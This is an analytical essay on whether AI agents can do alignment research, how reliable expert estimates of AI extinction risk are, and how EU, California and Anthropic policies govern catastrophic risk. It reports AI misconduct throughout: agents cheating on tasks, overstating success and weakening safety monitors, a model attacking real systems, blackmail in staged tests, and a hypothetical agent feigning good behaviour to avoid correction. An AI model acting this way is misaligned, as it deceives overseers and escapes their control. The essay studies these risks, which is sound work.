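Agents can already do some alignment research very well. Chen and colleagues set agents to work on ten known failures, and the agents overtook the best human ideas after an average of about six hours. They cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and revise their methods, which the people could not, and because their score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also excluded the 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs in which they detected cheating. Most relevant here, people had chosen three to five benchmarks for each failure, and improvements did not generalise when the agents had only one.

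### A chain of assessments

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that this kind of success will extend to the whole problem. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

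They picture AI development as a chain that begins with Agent 0, which people have somehow confirmed is not scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on aligning a more capable successor, Agent 1. The team combines everything it learns into an overall safety assessment, which includes an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, including on the assessment of Agent 2. People delegate more of the research at each step, and the chain can in principle continue up to superintelligence.

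The estimate has to be calibrated as well as low. If developers gave a hundred different models a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one of them should turn out to be scheming. If a model will do alignment research, developers also have to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next model.

The plan could fail because an early agent deliberately sabotages the research. Bowkis and colleagues set this possibility aside, which favours the plan. EconoTimes notes that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, though this alone does not show that they were scheming. The researchers might also find no way to align the next model, but they would then know this and could stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong.

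### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise pictures of buses, though nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, because neither the people nor an AI trained on their approval will detect the error.

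In an audit like those in AuditBench, counting how many planted flaws the investigator found is fairly clear-cut. What a 58 percent success rate implies about natural flaws in a more capable model matters more for a safety assessment, but has no clear-cut answer. Even work that looks clear-cut involves judgement. For example, an agent that tests another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

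Capabilities researchers have an easier time because they can train a model, measure the ability they want, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know what a powerful model would do if it could cause serious harm, but they can't safely give it the chance. They have to study proxies, such as honesty tests, planted flaws and readings of internal activity, then judge how much each one reveals about how the model would behave in that situation.

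Leike seems to accept much of this. He wrote in a later post on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate, which is why his team had its automated researchers study how to supervise work that people can judge only weakly.

### Why reviewers may miss an AI's mistakes

Reviewers already have many errors to catch in current models' work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that AIs often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger tasks and ones that are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. People can still spot many of these errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues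 give five reasons why this may change.

Training puts *optimisation pressure* on an AI to produce research that looks right to human judges, which removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body of research contains 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They find 82 and miss 18. Training then eliminates nine tenths of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones. The research is now better, and only about 10 mistakes get past the reviewers. But they catch only about 9 of the 19 that remain, so they should expect to have missed roughly one mistake for each one they find.

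More research can cancel that improvement. If agents write ten times as many papers of the same quality, about 100 mistakes will get through, even if reviewers somehow keep up. A larger body of evidence also has more hidden connections between its parts.

Agents may also make *alien mistakes*, which human colleagues wouldn't make and reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. This reason is weaker than the others, because an odd mistake can also be easier to notice.

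Arguments about aligning superintelligence may eventually use concepts that people cannot follow, and people would then be unable to find the errors however carefully they checked. This applies more to later stages of the research than to today's. AI agents' work may also be more correlated than people's, because copies of one model share the same weights, training data and blind spots.

### Three studies and one assumption

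Correlation can ruin an assessment even when each study reports its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose three studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that all three rely on one assumption, which fails 5 percent of the time and misleads all of them when it does. For each study still to mislead 10 percent of the time overall, it must mislead about 5.3 percent of the time when the assumption holds, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The chance that all three mislead is then

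0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

The combined evidence is about 50 times more likely to mislead, even though each study is as reliable as before. For someone who initially gave the model a 20 percent chance of scheming, three clean results from studies that never raise false alarms would lower that chance to about 1 in 4,000 if the studies' errors were independent, but only to about 1 in 80 with the shared assumption.

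Seven more studies built on the same assumption would leave the figure at 5 percent. Adding one study that doesn't rely on the assumption, and that has an independent 10 percent chance of being misleading, would cut it to 0.5 percent. Developers should therefore care more about how their studies differ than about how many they have. Anthropic's risk formula has the same problem, since several of its inputs depend on the claim that models can't undermine oversight.

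Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how models acquire their characters. A reader could spot that link, and safety engineers have diagrams to map such dependencies, but other links will be unknown. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the result then depends on the agent's choice.

### Correcting a mistake in time

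Science often recovers from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. The experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give up the idea, and the delay did little harm. An over-optimistic safety assessment could do more harm, because developers might start using a misaligned model before anyone finds the error, and that model would then help to assess its successor.

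Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is more hopeful, arguing that people who can't solve alignment can still catch and fix misalignment in early systems. The incidents of 2026 partly support this, because developers discovered serious failures, survived them and changed their tests. But catching mistakes afterwards works only while the mistakes are survivable and developers can correct them faster than new models arrive. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report already came out after a newer model's release.

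### Can supervision and training keep up?

One reply is that people can supervise AI better with scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones or has two AIs debate a claim so that a person only has to settle the point that decides it. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment is to the next model. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

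Developers could instead train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. In Anthropic's training experiments, good behaviour sometimes carried over surprisingly far and sometimes hardly at all. Developers would have to know in advance which to expect, because nobody can reliably grade the harder task.

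Small steps between models should make each assessment easier, since Agent N will be nearly as capable as the model it is assessing, but they also require more assessments. If each of ten steps has an independent 2 percent chance of letting a scheming model through, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Twenty steps with a 1 percent chance each give about the same total, so halving the size of the steps reduces the overall risk only if it more than halves the risk of each. A new ability could also invalidate many earlier studies at once, even if a small step produced it.

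Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has most of these faults too. If companies are going to build more capable models anyway, refusing AI's help might only lead to less alignment research and equally unreliable assessments. This is a strong argument for giving agents crisp work, but a weaker one for letting them make the final judgement, because people with different training and views may at least make different mistakes.

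### What would show that the plan is working

The chain's own record will not be enough evidence. Even if twenty successive models were judged not to be scheming, the failure rate per model could still be as high as 14 percent under the rule for clean tests, and some of those judgments might be wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on fuzzy tasks with known answers. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from finished projects that were not in the agents' training data, and see whether they reach the right conclusions as often as people do. They could ask non-experts to supervise work that normally only an expert can judge, then compare their verdicts with the expert's. They could also plant errors in a set of papers and count how many an AI-assisted review team finds.

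Agents' ability to combine evidence needs its own test, using forecasts of events that tend to happen together. When agents give three linked predictions a 1 percent chance of all failing, all three should fail in about one case in a hundred. If all three fail in five cases in a hundred, the agents' safety assessments are probably overconfident too.

It would be encouraging if reviewers caught most planted errors even as the agents became more capable than the reviewers, and if researchers correctly predicted, before running the test, which skills would carry over. A rising score on existing safety benchmarks would be much weaker evidence, because agents can already raise those scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so developers would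 do well to run these tests while experts can still check the answers.

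## Expert judgement about the difficulty and the risk

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction caused by AI by counting past cases, as an insurer can for house fires, because there have been none. Tests and incident records can inform an estimate, but someone still has to judge how much evidence they provide about a catastrophe they don't include.

Waiting would show little about whose judgement is best. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible, and one puts the chance of extinction over the next ten years at 1 percent while the other puts it at 10 percent. If the ten years pass safely, the probability that the first forecaster was right rises from 50 percent to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or about 52 percent.

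### Surveys of AI researchers

In the best-known survey, from October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it contacted about 20,000 people and 15 percent responded. Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median probability was 5 percent when the question asked about future AI advances in general, whether or not it added "within the next 100 years", and 10 percent when it asked about people's inability to control AI as the cause.

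The last figure is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. But the median exaggerates the inconsistency. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a few answers change. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent varied less, from 38 to 51 percent depending on the wording. Some respondents gave very high estimates, which makes the average much higher than the median. For the general question, it was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

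These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show that their estimates of the risk of extinction have risen, since someone could favour slowing down because of a 1 percent risk or because of job losses.

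An even larger survey found less alarm. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in summer 2024 to find out whether the public debate, with its extreme promises and threats, reflected their opinions. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent thought AI has more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. When the survey asked, "What worries you most about AI?", existential threat was not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

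The two surveys are consistent with each other. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, worry more about misinformation because it is already happening, and still expect AI to do more good than harm. The open question shows which concerns researchers raise unprompted, while the probability question shows how seriously they take a danger when asked about it.

### Wording and missing answers

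Some people may write "5 percent" when they mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way, a difference that would turn 5 percent into roughly 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who meant a tiny number would probably have entered 0 or 1. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but the effect is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with AI researchers.

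Expert estimates also depend on exactly what the experts were asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than that. According to *Introducing LEAP*, another expert panel's report had to correct its wording because it had presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say that such progress had occurred.

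Non-response can also bias the results. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If everyone who shared this view declined, the results would exaggerate researchers' concern.

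AI Impacts has some good evidence that the distortion is limited. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 percent, so safety enthusiasts alone can't have produced that figure. But that comparison doesn't show how many sceptics stayed away. About half of respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more. If a tenth of non-respondents were sceptics avoiding the survey, and the rest resembled the respondents, that share would fall only to about 46 percent. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond as others, it would fall to a third.

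More strongly selected groups can give very different answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI and existential risk gave a median of about 50 percent when asked a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the event. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models answered the same question with about 10 percent. The models learned from much of the same text, including people's published estimates, so their answers are not independent.

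### Individual estimates

People in the field call their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 percent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It cautions that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly.

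In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10 percent or more and called this "ridiculously high". Christiano gave no number but described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

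Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, though he is "not claiming precision". The number reflects several basic disagreements that he doesn't expect anyone to resolve before it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

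| Source of the estimate | Figure | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, general question | 5% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit |
| 272 experts in 2026 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks | Harm such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss | 2025 to 2030 |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No limit, though he thinks the next two to ten years will decide it |

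These figures can't be averaged, and they are easily misreported. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes the estimate as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which is six years too early.

Forecasters can test their skill on nearer questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one group's median predictions for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three quarters of that group also gave advanced AI more than a 10 percent chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy is a reason to listen to them about next year's models, but predicting a test score is very different from predicting what a superintelligence would do. People also disagree about measurable questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the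 median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, while people with outstanding forecasting records expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037.

### A scale of difficulty

Much of the disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is. Anthropic has said that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere "from very easy to impossible" (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Chris Olah of Anthropic drew this range as a chart, with reference points including the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem.

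The chart uses steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP as examples of increasing difficulty. Engineers improved steam engines by building them, watching some fail and fixing the faults. Apollo needed an enormous, organised effort, and much of it had to work the first time people relied on it. P versus NP may need ideas nobody has had. Each person spreads probability over the whole range, so two people can agree that alignment might be easy and still disagree about how likely it is to be very hard. MIRI thinks the necessary research could take generations, and it puts most of its probability towards the hard end.

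### Hubinger's case that the hard part is still ahead

Hubinger set out his reasons in November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document for his colleagues. He thinks current models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a median human would reach, though he would find it a close call. If solving alignment only meant removing bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he would place the problem at the steam-engine end and expect developers to succeed. But he thinks it may well be as hard as Apollo, and that little evidence has emerged to rule this out.

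One reason is that people can still check what models do. When a reviewer can read a record of a model's work and see what went wrong, developers can correct it and try again. If a system is much smarter than its reviewers, they may no longer know which answers are wrong. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike says that researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

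Hubinger's other reason is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons. In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would become a catastrophic problem.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5%, because larger models have mostly remained predictors without goals of their own |
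| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to recognise |
| Reinforcement learning on long, real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the greatest concern, and hardly encountered yet |

If the three were independent, the 2024 estimates would imply a 32 to 43 percent chance of at least one catastrophic problem. Hubinger doesn't combine them this way, and a catastrophic problem might not kill everyone within ten years, so the combined estimate doesn't conflict with his later figure.

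The third source worries him most because companies have good commercial reasons to train an AI to run a business for months or years. Such work rewards acquiring money and influence, and enough training on it might select for an agent with consistent long-term goals. If those goals were wrong, the agent would have a reason to behave well during training to avoid having them changed. In 2025 developers had done little training of this kind, so the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence about how models trained this way would behave.

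### The case for optimism

A reply in the comments on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that alignment is on track to be solved, partly because of Anthropic's work. Its main argument is that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. AI has improved smoothly, and training a new model is expensive, so no single model is likely to gain a decisive advantage. Each aligned model can then help supervise a successor that is only slightly smarter.

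The commenter also thinks some older predictions have failed, because AI did not pass through the human range in minutes and today's models behave more like a multitude of humans than like ruthless optimisers. On this view, the models learned a detailed idea of goodness from human writing, and it would take a great deal of selection to remove it in training. If so, an agent that has learned to let people correct its goals may continue to let them, even if a perfectly calculating agent would resist.

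Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope and that it might work. But he worries that a misaligned model could pass on its aims by helping to design its successor, without having to take over the world itself. He also argues that AI ability grows exponentially, so each model may be further ahead of its supervisor than the last one was. Another commenter objects that exponential growth becomes linear if one measures its logarithm, and that progress looks linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. In reply, Hubinger cites the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue and in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

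Neither measure settles the argument, which depends on how well one model can supervise the next. Researchers could test this more directly by planting flaws in each new model, as in AuditBench, and counting how many its predecessor finds. A steady success rate over several generations would support the optimists, and a falling one would support Hubinger.

Researchers can be optimistic about alignment and still think the risk is serious. Transformer reports that Dalrymple, who proposed Guaranteed Safe AI with colleagues, finds current models more aligned than he had expected. The low end of his range for existential risk is still 5 percent, about the same as the median in the 2023 survey.

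### The case against the extinction framing

Other critics object to putting a number on the risk at all. Dietterich argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. Shendruk says figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them, and that they distract people from what is really going on.

Shendruk is right that 10 percent here is nothing like a 10 percent chance of rain, which forecasters can check against thousands of past days. AI Impacts accepts that experts' forecasts are often inconsistent and unreliable, but still sees two uses for them. They disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, and governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway, so it helps to make the guess explicit. These are good reasons to ask experts for forecasts, but they don't justify treating the forecasts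 as measurements.

Whether such numbers distract people from present harms depends on how people respond to them. Responding with better outside audits, for example, could reduce both kinds of harm. It would help to know whether attention to one danger has reduced the money or staff devoted to the other.

### What would change people's minds

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that persistent trouble with deception, reward hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards would be evidence that alignment is hard, while remedies that keep working as models grow would be evidence that it is easier. By this standard, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Several newer models cheat less than older ones, but Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems despite its alignment training.

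The same results often support both sides. The blackmail in Anthropic's staged scenes was blatant, and the optimistic commenter expects misaligned characters to keep misbehaving in ways people can verify. Hubinger finds the blatancy worrying because it suggests that training has not yet produced the more capable characters that would be harder to recognise. Both expect misbehaviour in today's models to be obvious, so finding more of it can't show which of them is right.

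An optimist could also say of the summer's break-ins that developers noticed them, disclosed them and improved their tests, as engineers should, while a pessimist could say that Anthropic's audits had missed the problem before release. People also drew different policy lessons from the Hugging Face attack and the warnings that followed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", while the Trump administration saw slowing down as a threat too, because China would not pause.

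Evidence is more useful when the two sides predict different results. If developers trained agents extensively on long business tasks and independent methods found no hidden power-seeking, Hubinger's largest worry should shrink, much as his estimate for pre-training did. If such agents did seek power and the previous generation of models failed to detect it, the optimists would lose their main argument. The commenter already concedes that developers' continued reliance on human reviewers should lower confidence in the optimistic view.

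### Interest and selection

Many of the people who make these estimates work for the companies they are judging, and it isn't obvious which way this biases them. Calling a product dangerous also advertises its power, and strict rules could protect established companies from new rivals. But employees who own shares have a reason to play down dangers that might lead to a ban. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 AI company employees and executives wanted an international way to slow development. Readers could take this as a sincere warning or as self-interest. By September, China was calling the companies' campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

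The surveys partly address this problem. AI Impacts found median estimates of at least 5 percent among both industry and academic researchers, so company employees did not create the concern. Hubinger wrote his 2025 argument for colleagues before publishing it, so he is less likely to have devised it for publicity.

Selection may bias safety researchers' judgements more than dishonesty does. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to join a safety team, and someone who thinks it intolerable may leave. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports, for example, that a departing Anthropic employee accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Those who remain will tend to be worried enough to work on the problem but hopeful enough to stay, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

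Outsiders' views can help correct for this. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This figure doesn't depend on whether the risk is 5 percent or 50, but it does depend on the size of the reduction, which is just as hard to measure. Outsiders also see less of the evidence, and when they ask a company for more, as METR has, they depend on its cooperation.

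## The standards set by governments and company policies

A company can refuse to give outsiders evidence about its models unless a law or its own published policy requires it to. To be useful, such a rule has to state what the company must show, to whom, with what evidence, and what happens if it fails to do so. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments, according to a call for research proposals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The European Union and California have since made related duties law, though neither has stated in numbers how much catastrophic risk is too much.

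### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, and the European Commission can add others. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Most of the large Western developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

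Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. An agent that ignored a stop order would fit this description even if it had gained no unusual power.

The Code leaves it to each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, but prescribes how to do it:

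1. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond anything its models have reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and safeguards.
3. It tests the model, in most cases with help from independent evaluators.
4. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision and naming foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
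5. If the risk is unacceptable, it does not go ahead. It may have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it completes more than 20 percent of a set of sabotage tasks. With a safety margin of five points, a model that completes 14 percent passes and one that completes 16 percent fails. A careless company could choose easy limits, a small margin or unsuitable tasks, but it has to defend its choices to the AI Office, which can disagree. The fourth step also addresses a fault that METR found in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which never specified what misbehaviour would count against its conclusion.

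From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mostly requires companies to be open. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it requires the most of those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single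 incident of certain kinds, including one in which a model evades the control of its developer or user.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These internal-use summaries are valuable because companies run the most capable models internally before releasing them.

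Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as an incident if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The agents in the summer's published incidents were taking hacking tests, which had a different purpose, so the exemption might not cover them.

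Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. A more serious weakness is that the law sets no minimum level of safety for models. Companies must keep their own promises, however modest, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. However, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that makes vague promises still can't lie about what it has found.

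SB 53's definition of a frontier model may be out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold, and many had used far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). If Kaplan's figures include all the training that SB 53 counts, these models fall outside the definition, though Anthropic can still report on them voluntarily. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can correct mistakes by adding models. California's legislators would have to change the law, although SB 53 requires a yearly official review of its definitions, starting in January 2027.

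### How good the evidence is

These duties depend on someone being able to measure how dangerous a model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. It also found that testing has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but there was little evidence of how well the frameworks' safeguards work in practice.

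Bengio and his colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. The incidents of 2026 happened after the report's evidence cutoff, and they mostly confirm the doubts it raised about testing, since Anthropic's audits had missed the severe misalignment in Claude Mythos 5.

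Easy tests are losing their value for a different reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind justify releasing their models partly by citing upper limits on the risk. A test can provide such a limit only while models fail it. If a model can't answer basic questions about laboratory work, it probably can't guide a beginner through a complicated biological project. Once a model answers them all correctly, the test no longer shows that the risk is low. It doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions is much easier than doing the work.

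### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

This kind of uncertainty was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It would not train or release the model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic activated one such set, ASL-3, in May 2025. It had left the sets for much more capable models largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

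Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not as "hard commitments".

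The company gives three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown whether it was high. More powerful models came out before such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no single company could provide some of the safeguards that later models might need. For example, the research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting a model's weights "currently not possible".

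These reasons reflect a collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all developers together create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic contributes one percentage point of this, but its research and example keep the other developers' share two points lower. If a pause ended both its contribution and its influence, the total would rise to 11 percent. If the influence were worth only half a point, the same pause would lower the total to 9.5 percent. The argument therefore depends on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the risk from other developers. Nobody has measured this, and Anthropic has an interest in a high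 estimate.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

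### Who decides what counts as a strong argument?

Neither promise covers a close race against a less careful rival, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely situation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls the document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He argues that nothing in it has to happen before Anthropic releases a model, and that the company decides whether its own argument is strong. He also worries that Anthropic no longer has to stay ready to pause, and that other companies will feel less pressure to make firm promises.

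The objection that companies judge themselves seems right. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous. These checks are useful, but everyone involved belongs to the company or its governance structure. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusion. Anthropic largely concedes the point, writing that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers' arguments are adequate. Mowshowitz sees a danger in that too, because a government with an arbitrary veto over new models could use it to pressure companies for other reasons.

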